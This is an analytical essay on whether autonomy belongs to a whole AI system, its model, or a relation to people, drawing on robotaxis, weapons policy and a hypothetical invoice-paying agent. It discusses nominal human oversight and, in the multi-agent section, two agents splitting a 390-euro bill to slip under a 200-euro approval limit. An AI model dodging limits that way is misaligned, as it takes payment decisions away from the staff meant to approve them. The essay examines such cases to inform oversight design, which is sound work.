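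Several companies told Senator Markey that a car which loses contact with remote staff can pull over safely without them. The companies take this as proof that the car does not depend on people. Markey's office argues that the car does rely on remote staff, because it stops working until the connection returns.

Both are right, but about different tasks. If the companies' descriptions are accurate, the vehicle is autonomous from remote staff in steering, braking and coming to a safe stop. It is not fully autonomous from them in completing trips, because some trips would end at the roadside without their help. The service as a whole, including its staff, completes trips and deals with accidents. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries, on 24th Street in Santa Monica, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

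Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the robotaxi and remote assistant together are acceptably safe. That combination is the right unit for judging safety, since the Austin car had stopped correctly and passed the bus only after the assistant answered. It is less useful for judging autonomy, because a service that includes its own staff is autonomous only from its passengers, which is also true of an ordinary taxi with a driver.

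Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* (2026) notes that all of Tesla's robotaxis in California have safety drivers behind the wheel. Under California's rules, whether a test vehicle counts as autonomous depends on what it is capable of or designed for, even if a person is monitoring it and ready to take over. That makes sense for a regulator who wants to oversee the technology before the driver leaves, but a passenger cannot tell from the legal label whether the car is driving without human help.

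### Approval that nobody refuses

May Mobility's staff approve some of the choices their vehicles propose, much as the clerk approves payments in arrangement C. Suppose she has approved 400 payments in a row. If she approves everything, C and D result in the same payments, and the only differences are that in C she starts the work and small payments wait for her click.

C still has human approval by design, but the approver's record alone may not show whether her approval has any effect. She may be approving without reading, or the system may have made no mistakes for her to catch.

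How much we can learn from the record depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose she reads carefully enough to stop half of all wrong payments. If one request in fifty is wrong, she refuses one request in a hundred on average, and the chance of 400 approvals in a row is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. The record would then be strong evidence that she is not really checking. If only one request in a thousand is wrong, the chance is 0.9995⁴⁰⁰, or about 82%, and the record is what we would expect from a reasonably attentive clerk.

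As the software improves, a long run of approvals shows less about how well the reviewer is checking its work. She also has a harder time staying attentive, as some of Anthropic's users did, because almost everything she reads is correct.

The office can test whether the clerk is checking invoices by putting 20 forged ones among the real ones over a few months, with the bank transfer disabled for the forgeries. A clerk who catches only one forgery in five has about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of approving all 20, so if she approves them all, her approval is nominal. C then has only the safeguards it would have without a clerk, but the office can still blame her when something goes wrong.

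Even a diligent clerk can fail this test. If her screen shows only the supplier's name and a sum, she cannot recognise a forgery. To refuse for a good reason, she needs the order, enough time, and a manager who does not complain about late payments. The Austin agent's wrong answer raises similar questions about what the agent could see and how quickly the tool encouraged a reply.

A refusal rate above zero does not prove good oversight either. A clerk who rejects a random tenth of requests looks active in the statistics, but if a tenth of the requests are wrong, she blocks nine valid payments on average for every wrong one. Good oversight requires her decision to depend on the invoice. In terms of the entropy measures, knowing which invoices are forged should reduce the uncertainty about which ones she refuses. The reduction is zero for a clerk who rejects at random, and also for one who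 approves everything, since there is no uncertainty about her decisions to begin with.

### Weapons that select and engage

The US military's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether the weapon or a person selects the targets. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the 2023 version removes the word "human". The change makes little difference, because the new text defines an operator as a person.

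Selecting a target means deciding what to attack, and engaging it means attacking it. Under the definition, whether a weapon is autonomous depends far more on who selects the target than on how much the weapon does by itself. A missile that flew a long way and steered around obstacles by itself would still be semi-autonomous if a person chose its target. A stationary gun would be autonomous if its software chose the targets and fired.

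A weapon can still count as autonomous if a person is able to stop it. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes in full the 2012 definition, which expressly includes weapons that operators can override, provided the weapons can proceed without further input. By this standard, a supervisor with a stop button is in the same position as the F-16 pilot. The paper also says that no internationally agreed definition existed, so debates in other countries have widely used the American one.

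The US Department of Defense applies its policy on autonomy in weapons to functions, as do the engineers who rate driving features. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems", including armed platforms with people on board. A crewed aircraft could therefore have an autonomous weapon function, just as the F-16 has an automatic recovery function, without anyone calling the whole aircraft autonomous.

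#### A model that only summarises

Suppose a language model summarizes 300 intelligence reports in one page. An officer reads the summary, consults other sources and decides whether to attack anything. The model has neither selected nor engaged a target in the directive's sense, so it is not part of an autonomous weapon, even if it produced the summary without help.

Now suppose the model outputs a ranked list of three vehicles, and the officer picks one. She has selected the target, so a weapon that attacks only that vehicle is semi-autonomous. But the model has narrowed her choice to three of perhaps hundreds of vehicles. If she always picks the first and has no time to check it, her selection is as nominal as the clerk's approval. The definition does not specify how much thought a selection requires.

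Finally, suppose a program sends the first entry on the list directly to a launcher, which fires without further input. The whole is now an autonomous weapon system and the model is a component, even though the list could be identical to the one the officer read. The European Commission distinguishes between a recommendation and a decision in the same way.

A company that supplies a model for writing summaries therefore cannot tell from the outputs alone whether its customer has made the model part of a weapon. It would need to know what receives the summaries and whether a person decides how to act on them.

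The definition also does not mention where the software runs. A model in a distant data centre whose output directs a launcher over a radio link takes part in selecting the target as much as a copy on board a drone would. A model can therefore be part of an autonomous weapon without being on it, just as a remote agent in Michigan was relevant to a car in Texas. Location still matters because a link can fail or lag, and because a company can withdraw access to a model on its own servers more easily than it can recall an installed copy.

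The directive's general safeguard requires the design of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This covers the officer with the ranked list, who would otherwise fall in the lightly regulated category, though much depends on what counts as appropriate. Human Rights Watch notes that the directive's list of possible causes of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. The Department of Defense therefore already treats the operator as part of the system when explaining failures.

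### Several agents

The other parties inside the disputed boundary can be agents as well as people. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that a group of fairly simple agents, together with people and their environment, can have a kind of agency that no member has alone.

Miehling and colleagues define functional agency by three conditions, which build on Kenton and colleagues' test for adaptation. A system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. Each condition comes in degrees. A thermostat meets only the first, and in the simplest way. They describe functional agency as autonomy in means, not in ends, so a system can have a great deal of it while someone else sets all of its goals.

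A version of the invoice office shows how a group could meet conditions that its members do not. One agent exchanges mail with suppliers and keeps notes but cannot pay. Another can pay but reads only the notes. When a supplier reports that its bank account has closed, the first agent records the new details and the second uses them for the next payment. The pair has adapted to the change, though the second agent could not have detected it alone and the first could not have paid into the new account.

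This supports the claim about adaptation but not a stronger claim that something mysterious appears at the level of the group, because anyone with both agents' records can follow the change from the letter to the note to the payment. Miehling and colleagues draw on mechanisms from other fields in a position paper, so they give reasons to expect such effects but do not measure their size. They also credit a language model with keeping context that, in practice, a scaffold keeps for it.

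Limits on each agent's permissions may also fail to limit the system as a whole. Suppose the office limits each payment made without a clerk's approval to 200 euros, and the writing agent accepts a supplier's offer to split a bill of 390 euros into two invoices of 195. The paying agent pays both. Each agent has stayed within its permissions, but together they have spent 390 euros on one order without a clerk's approval. To prevent this, the office would also have to set a limit for each order or supplier.

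The boundary the designers drew may also differ from the one that explains what happens. Suppose two departments each run a copy of D and regard the copies as separate systems, but both copies share a file of notes about suppliers. If one copy saves the note "this supplier's invoices are always correct", the other may stop checking that supplier's invoices. An inspector who examined either copy alone would find no reason for the change.

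Miehling and colleagues count everything outside an agentic system as its environment, including other agents. So the second copy of D is part of the system or part of its environment, depending on where one starts. An experiment can help decide how to treat the two copies. If changing the notes that one copy writes alters what the other pays, the office should test and supervise them together, whatever the diagram shows. If the payments stay the same across a wide range of notes, it is reasonable to treat the copies separately. This is the same method as holding one of two linked switches still to see whether the other stops.

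### Who answers for the whole

When people and several pieces of software share a task, the people and organizations involved can blame one another for a mistake. If an office makes a wrong payment, for example, the clerk can say that they relied on a model, the model's developer can say that it did not choose the payment limit, and the office can say that it did not train the model. Regulators and courts still have to decide whom to hold responsible.

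California's rules for self-driving vehicles pick the manufacturer. If a vehicle seems to break a traffic law in autonomous mode, a police officer can issue the manufacturer with a notice of noncompliance. The rules define "manufacturer" to include a company that installs autonomous technology in someone else's vehicle, so the responsibility goes to whoever made the vehicle autonomous and not necessarily to whoever built the car. If the Austin incident had happened in California, the notice would have gone to the company, although the wrong answer came from a person. (A separate investigation could still ask how the company had trained that person.)

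Privacy regulators can stop an AI system from operating without necessarily correcting the model inside it. Sun and colleagues describe how Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model inside it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures to the system, but these did not change the model's weights, which the data may already have influenced.

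Clearview AI, a US company, trained its facial recognition system on up to three billion images. Regulators said that the system as a whole violated people's privacy, but the company replied that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of facial data it searched. Clearview continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues caution that differences in privacy law mainly explain these outcomes, so the case does not show that either way of drawing the system's boundary prevailed.

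In the AlienChat case, the Shanghai court held the convicted developers responsible because they controlled the system around the model, even though they had not trained the model itself. An office would be in a comparable position if it raised D's payment limit to 5,000 euros and then blamed the model's developer for a large wrong payment.

The comparison is limited because AlienChat's developers were on trial for what their app wrote, not for anything it did unsupervised. Obscene text is itself the harm, whereas a model's output can cause a wrong payment only if someone has connected the model to a bank. A court therefore has even more reason in a payment case to look at the person who made the connection.

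## Does autonomy belong to the whole or to a part?

A court can order an office to compensate for a wrong payment without deciding what was autonomous when the money left. People who try to decide this give four answers. Autonomy may belong to D as a whole, to the model inside it, or to either one depending on how one describes the system. It may also be a relation between the software, the people around it and the task.

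### The case for the whole

To see a job through alone, a system has to start the work, observe the situation, choose a step, carry it out and keep going until the job is done. From this list one can argue as follows:

1. Whatever settles invoices autonomously must do all five of these things.
2. None of D's components does all five. The trigger starts the work but chooses nothing, the model chooses but cannot send a letter, and the payment tool moves money only on request.
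3. D as a whole does all five.
4. So D settles invoices autonomously, and none of its components does.

The list doesn't need to include initiation, since D would keep its operational independence even if a clerk had to start each run. The argument still holds without it, because no single part, whether the trigger, the model, the memory or a tool, can observe, choose, act and persist by itself.

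The word "component" causes more trouble, because an engineer can also divide D into just two parts, the screen that shows the manager yesterday's payments and everything else. "Everything else" is then a component, and it does all five things, since D would settle invoices equally well without the screen. D is also a component of the office. If no component could be autonomous, D couldn't be either, and it would be hard to explain Auto GCAS, the part of a piloted F-16 that can pull the aircraft out of a dive by itself.

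The argument supports the narrower conclusion that a part lacking one of the necessary abilities is not autonomous, and that the smallest assembly with all of them is autonomous. In D, that assembly is roughly the model, the loop, the memory, the tools and the permission to use them.

### Does the model do the real work?

The agent loop that runs D is about fifteen lines of code, none specific to invoices. With other instructions and tools, the same code could book flights. The model's weights account for most of the difference between a good invoice handler and a bad one, so it may seem odd to give the loop any credit.

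One reply is that a trivial part can still be necessary. Adding a stamp takes far less effort than writing a letter, but the post office won't deliver the letter without one. This reply is correct but insufficient, because someone can accept that the loop is necessary and still insist that the model makes the important contribution.

A better reply is that doing most of the work is different from being independent. A translator may write every word of a book and still have very little independence, if he must wait for the publisher to approve each sentence before starting the next. In arrangement A, the model may do the only difficult part of the job, which is finding that a total is wrong, while the clerk just looks up the order and makes the payment. Yet few people would call A autonomous.

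The code also matters more than the objection implies. In ARC Prize's tests, the same model's scores differed by more than 35 percentage points between two harnesses. Still, the objection does show that good models are scarcer than loops, which matters in practice. Anyone with access to a capable model can build a simple agent around it in an afternoon, so regulators have good reason to pay attention to models before anyone has built the agent.

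### The widget argument

The Defense Science Board took a similar view of military drones in 2012. It preferred to call autonomy a capability of the larger system, produced by combining human and machine abilities, and criticised definitions that "express autonomy as a widget or discrete component".

The board's reasons were mostly practical. The military services had drawn up roadmaps of functions to add to a vehicle's computer, and the board found that this produced brittle designs that needed extra staff and adapted poorly to new missions. It also rejected the idea that adding autonomy could fix a badly designed vehicle. An office would make the same mistake if it bought a better model to replace a clerk, then had to hire another clerk to answer suppliers confused by the model's letters.

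Bradshaw and colleagues took the widget argument further. They hold that autonomy is "an idealized characterization of observed or anticipated interactions" between a machine, its work and the situation, rather than a discrete property or a kind of technology. They draw a comparison with a Navy SEAL, whom people usually regard as highly autonomous. He relies on his team for functions no individual could perform, and the team relies on the wider naval mission.

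They also argue that automating one task changes the tasks that remain. The owner of a household robot no longer does the chore but has to set the robot's goals and watch its progress. Similarly, the clerks in D's office no longer compare totals, but somebody has to notice when D has saved a wrong note about a supplier.

These arguments support the case for the whole less than they seem to, because the board and Bradshaw and colleagues include people in the whole. If autonomy belongs to the team of clerks and software, D's software is only part of what is autonomous, and we learn nothing about whether D is independent of the clerks.

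The board was not consistent either. The same report says that, for its purposes, any capability people delegate to the machine is autonomous, and its examples include analysing images and monitoring a plan. By that standard, even arrangement A has an autonomous capability, because the clerk delegates checking the total. The widget argument is convincing as a warning to buyers that no single product makes a system autonomous regardless of what surrounds it, but it doesn't show whether autonomy belongs to the whole or to a part.

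### A whole with simpler parts

Miehling and colleagues make a more theoretical case for the whole. In their account, tools have no agency, because something has to call them with exact instructions. A language model has some, because it can adapt its output to its context, but it has learned only correlations between prompts and responses. Tool use, memory and interaction can give the whole system more agency than any of its components.

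Miehling and colleagues also make the stronger claim that two agents can together have a degree of autonomy over goals, even if each alone can decide only how to pursue a goal it has received. In their view, this happens when one agent splits a task and assigns part of it to the other, because the first agent then sets a goal for the second.

This seems to confuse one agent with the pair. If D's writing agent asks the paying agent to settle a bill, settling it is a goal for the paying agent, but for the pair it is a means to a goal that the office, not the pair, set.

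Miehling and colleagues are more convincing when they add that the original task constrains each subgoal less as the chain gets longer. After twenty handovers, the last agent may be working towards a goal nobody in the office wanted. This is more like a misunderstanding than independence, though the difference may not matter to a supplier who receives the resulting letter.

### The case for the model

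The opposing argument starts from what happens when the office replaces a component:

1. If the office puts a better model into D and changes nothing else, D can settle more invoices alone.
2. If replacing a component changes what a system can do alone, then that ability is a disposition of the component.
3. A thing keeps its dispositions while nothing triggers them. A glass is fragile even in its box.
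4. So the model is already autonomous in the chat window of A, and the scaffold only releases what the model has.

METR's measurements support the first premise, since newer models completed much longer tasks in broadly similar scaffolds.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, give reasons for accepting the third. They distinguish agency, the capacity to act, from behaviour, which displays that capacity. The best poker player at the table is still the best after losing because of bad cards. Likewise, a brain keeps its capacity for agency when some constraint stops the body from carrying out what the brain intends. By analogy, A has the same "brain" as D but no "hands". Kagan and colleagues do not draw this conclusion about language models.

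The second premise is the weak one, because any component that makes a difference can pass the replacement test. When the office turned C into D, it changed the payment rule (and the trigger) but kept the same model and tools, and afterwards the system could pay small invoices on its own. The premise implies that this ability is a disposition of the payment rule, which is absurd.

A model also differs from a glass, which itself breaks when something triggers its fragility. When something triggers the model's disposition, the model only outputs text, and D pays the invoice. The model's ability to settle invoices is more like a key's ability to open a door, which depends on the lock. If the landlord changes the lock, the key can no longer open the door, although the key itself is the same. Similarly, if the office replaced the list of tools with one that the model handled badly, D would settle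 fewer invoices with the same weights.

Even if all of D's ability were in the weights, being disposed to act would not be the same as acting independently. NASA's early Mars rovers had the disposition but were not independent, because engineers directed them in detail. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, a disposition can supply at most self-sufficiency, because self-directedness also depends on what other people do.

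A defender of the model can make the weaker claim that it has a *capacity* for autonomy. This is much more plausible, and it makes sense of the AI Act's reference to a model's "level of autonomy". But such a capacity needs stated conditions, just as a chemist who calls a liquid flammable should give a temperature. Someone could test the claim that a model settles 95 of 100 invoices in a particular scaffold with particular tools, but not the bare claim that it is autonomous.

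### "Autonomy software"

The Defense Science Board itself may seem to treat autonomy as belonging to a part, because in the same 2012 report it recommended that the military services buy "autonomy software" separately from the vehicle. Each service was to start at least one open software project of this kind, preferably for a vehicle it already owned. The services could then upgrade the software and adapt to new missions without building new vehicles.

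The recommendation to buy autonomy software separately is compatible with the board's main view, because it is about purchasing. A component can contribute to the autonomy of many vehicles without being autonomous on its own, just as manufacturers sell seat belts separately, but a seat belt protects people only in a car. Still, the name "autonomy software" is unfortunate, because it encourages people to think of autonomy as a widget, which is the misunderstanding the board complained about.

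### Relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that whether something has agency depends on a *reference frame*, a set of choices an observer must make before answering. Agency here means the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, which is not quite the same as autonomy. A soldier under close orders, for example, steers outcomes towards a goal but is not left alone to do it. The argument is still relevant to autonomy because most definitions of autonomy also require a system that acts.

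They take four conditions for agency from earlier work in philosophy and argue that each depends on a choice. The last column applies their claims to D.

| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Example from Abel and colleagues | In arrangement D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings | Where the boundary runs | A stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or of the surroundings | Whether the file of notes belongs to D |
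| Source of action: the system originates what it does | Which variables go into the causal description | A wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it, while a bird flaps its own wings | Whether a payment originates in the model's output or in the manager's rule |
| Normativity: the system has goals | Which goals count as meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees could have the goal of setting 20 degrees | Whether D aims to settle invoices or only to continue text |
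| Adaptivity: the system adjusts its output to its input | Which changes count as adaptation | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but always the same output for the same input | Whether using a saved note counts as adapting |

Some mathematics supports the claim about goals. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to work out from a system's behaviour which rewards it is pursuing. A reward of zero for every outcome always fits, because every action is then as good as any other and any behaviour counts as optimal. To rule this solution out, the researchers need a further principle that the behaviour alone doesn't supply, such as a preference for simple explanations.

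Agency requires all four conditions, and each depends on a choice, so Abel and colleagues conclude that agency also depends on a choice. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system, so agency could not be an objective feature of anything.

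The objection is too hasty. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moves at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. Her speed depends on the frame of reference, but anyone can measure it once the frame is specified. Likewise, once we decide whether the notes belong to D and what counts as adapting, an experiment can show whether D adapts.

However, Abel and colleagues invite the objection by calling the choices arbitrary and treating them as if they were alike. Drawing a boundary specifies which thing we are talking about. If one person gives the population of a city and another gives the population of its metropolitan area, they don't disagree. Deciding which goals are meaningful is closer to defining a word. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, Pluto lost its status, but whether something is a planet did not become a matter of perspective. Abel and colleagues'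 argument shows that a speaker has to make these choices, but not that every choice is equally good. They leave open how to choose, although they mention a frame's power to explain and predict as one possible criterion.

### An attempt to do without frames

Kagan and colleagues propose to look inside the system instead. They sort systems into three classes by how they process information:

- Class I systems have no memory, and their output depends only on the present input.
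- Class II systems have internal states but process information by fixed rules.
- Class III systems change their own rules as a result of what they have done.

On this view, only Class III systems can have agency, though belonging to the class is not enough, so agency depends on a system's mechanisms and not on how impressive it looks from outside.

Anyone applying the scheme still has to make choices about the frame. The paper lists "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" under Class II, although both switch the heating fully on or fully off. The difference may be that a thermostat with two switching temperatures has to keep track of whether the heating is already on. If so, its class depends on whether the switch that holds this information counts as part of the thermostat.

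D raises a similar problem. A model with frozen weights applies one fixed transformation to its input, which suggests Class II at most. But because D keeps notes, what it did in January changes how it handles an invoice in December. That looks like Class III if the notes change D's rules, and like Class II if they are only a state that fixed rules take into account. Abel and colleagues described this choice about adaptivity.

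So an inspector has to choose a frame, but she can choose it in advance. If an office fixes the boundary of D before it runs the test, it can't later count its scanner as part of D when it reports good results and as part of the surroundings to excuse missing money.

### A relation between software, people and a task

Autonomy seems to be a relation, like being an aunt. A woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a child, although nothing in her has changed. Similarly, Auto GCAS became more independent of the student pilot when the pilot passed out, and a higher payment limit would make D more independent of the clerks, with no change to what either system can do. If autonomy can change while a system's abilities and inner workings stay the same, it can't consist of those alone.

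In its study of agents in use, Anthropic describes autonomy as "not a fixed property of a model or system". The study rated tool calls for autonomy on a 10-point scale. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9, while automatic checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0. Anthropic's models made all of these calls. The ratings are rough, because Claude produced them from limited context and several models may have been involved. But such a wide range would be hard to explain if each model had a fixed amount of autonomy.

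Still, a relation depends on the things it relates. One person is taller than another because of the height each has. An unsupervised brick is free from control but not autonomous, because it can't carry out any task. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone treat autonomy as a relation but, according to Sanchis, hold that this relation also derives from an agent's internal architecture.

Anthropic, too, must assume that a model has abilities that do not depend on what a particular user allows. Otherwise, the same study's conclusion that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice would not make sense. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic locates the core capabilities in the model but says that an agent's behaviour depends on the model, harness, tools and environment together. A well-trained model can still be exploited through an overly permissive tool.

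Anthropic also calls autonomy an "emergent" characteristic of a deployment, which makes it sound more mysterious than it needs to. In D, you can work out most of the autonomy from the trigger, the payment limit and a record of what the clerks do.

### People as part of the system

In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) distinguish computational artefacts, such as programs and robots, from AI systems. They define an AI system as an artefact together with the people who launch, monitor and use it and the social arrangements that give it meaning. A military drone strike, for example, counts as an act of war because governments treat it as one. They call overlooking these human contributions "sociotechnical blindness" and think it feeds exaggerated fears about machines beyond human control.

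They define autonomy as a property of the artefact, not of this larger whole. An artefact is autonomous if its course of action is determined while it runs, without human intervention, in response to conditions in its environment. Their example is a program that buys shares in the best company available. If two companies tie, a version that follows a rule, such as taking the first in alphabetical order, is more autonomous than one that asks its user which to buy. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers also runs without help, but it is not autonomous because its programmer settled every step in advance.

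This combination makes sense because a whole that contains the clerks can't be independent of them. If anything in the office is independent of them, it must be a smaller part, such as D's software. Johnson and Verdicchio's larger whole remains the right place to look for responsibility, since it includes the manager who set the payment limit. On this account, autonomy is a relation between one part of the sociotechnical system and the people in the rest of it.

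Their account of the limits on artefacts fits current systems less well. They argue that an artefact stays within what its designers specified, and that a robot can pull a trigger only if its software contains an instruction to do so. But an agent with access to a command line can now write programs that its designers never thought of. Its limits come more from its tools and permissions than from a written list of actions.

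### Composition and division

Two familiar mistakes make these disputes harder. The *fallacy of composition* is assuming that a whole has or lacks a property because its parts do. The *fallacy of division* is assuming that the parts have a property because the whole does.

Some inferences from parts to a whole are valid. If every part of a machine is made of steel, so is the machine. But if every part weighs less than a kilogram, the machine may still weigh a tonne. Independence in carrying out a task doesn't reliably carry over either, because a whole can have it while its parts lack it, or lack it while its parts have it.

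Someone commits the fallacy of division by reasoning that the model settles invoices alone because D does and the model is the intelligent part of D. Advertisements that promise a model will run a department come close to this. The fallacy of composition is just as common among sceptics, who say that nothing built from a language model can really act because the model only predicts the next token. By the same reasoning, a car can't drive because none of its parts can drive alone.

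Sanchis calls autonomy global if a definition applies it to the entire agent, and partial if it applies only to a part or aspect. A speaker who specifies which she means is much less likely to confuse the two. The F-16 with Auto GCAS, for example, has partial autonomy, because it can recover from a dive on its own, but no global autonomy.

### The Chinese room

The claim that D is autonomous although its model is not resembles a well-known reply to an argument in the philosophy of mind. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle asked readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a closed room. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to send back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding, since the man follows one and still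 understands no Chinese.

According to the *systems reply*, the man may not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook and notes does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

In the comparison with D, the model corresponds to the man and D to the whole room. The systems reply is right that if one component lacks a property, this doesn't show that the whole lacks it. The analogy holds to that extent, and it counts against the sceptics' argument about next tokens.

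The analogy fails at Searle's answer, in which the man in the room absorbs everything else in the system by memorising it. A model could absorb the office's instructions and its notes about suppliers through further training, but it couldn't memorise a working connection to the bank. Most of what the model lacks isn't information. If a single clerk took over all of D's functions, reading the mail, choosing the steps and making the payments herself, she would settle invoices independently. Putting the whole system inside one individual therefore gives that individual the ability to do the job alone, though whether it also gives them understanding remains disputed.

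The two questions also differ in how we could answer them. Philosophers still disagree about whether the room understands Chinese, and watching it answer more questions won't help. We can check whether D paid 180 euros without a clerk's approval by looking at the bank statement and the logs. Someone who agrees with Searle and thinks that D understands nothing about invoices can consistently accept that it pays them unsupervised.

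### The four views applied to A and D

| View | Arrangement A | Arrangement D |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy belongs to the whole | The software is not autonomous, because the clerk starts the work, looks up the order and pays | The software is autonomous in settling invoices up to 200 euros; above that, only D and a clerk together can finish |
| Autonomy is a disposition of the model | The model is as autonomous as in D, but the chat window gives it no way to act | The model is as autonomous as in A, and the scaffold lets it act |
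| Autonomy depends on the frame | If the boundary includes the clerk, the system can finish the job; if not, it can't | D can count as adaptive from one invoice to the next if the notes are part of it, but not if they are outside |
| Autonomy is a relation | The software is independent of the clerk only in how it words a reply | The software is independent of the clerks in choosing steps and making small payments, but not of the manager who sets the limit |

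The office changed a great deal between A and D, and a good account of autonomy should reflect that. The dispositional view does not, because it treats the model as equally autonomous in both. Its defenders can say that D uses a disposition that A leaves idle, but then people mean that use when they call D autonomous.

The choice of frame doesn't explain the difference either. Even if we draw the boundary around only the software both times, A can't settle an invoice and D can. Frames matter when two people describe the same arrangement differently, but here the arrangements differ.

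The case for the whole explains why D can finish a job that A cannot, since the office added a loop, tools and a trigger. It has more difficulty distinguishing C from D. C's software can observe, choose, persist and send a payment, just as D's can, and lacks only initiative, because a clerk starts each run. If autonomy consisted of these abilities alone, C and D would be almost equally autonomous, even though C has to wait for approval of every payment. An account that distinguishes them must also include their relation to the clerks.

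The relational view depends in turn on the case for the whole. Suppose the office gave A's chat window permission to pay up to 200 euros but did not connect it to the bank. The clerks would have given up control over small payments, but none would go out. D can pay an invoice by itself only if its components can together do the job and the people who could stop it let it proceed. The first condition depends on the components as a whole, though the model usually contributes the most skill. The manager can change the second instantly by editing a number in the settings.
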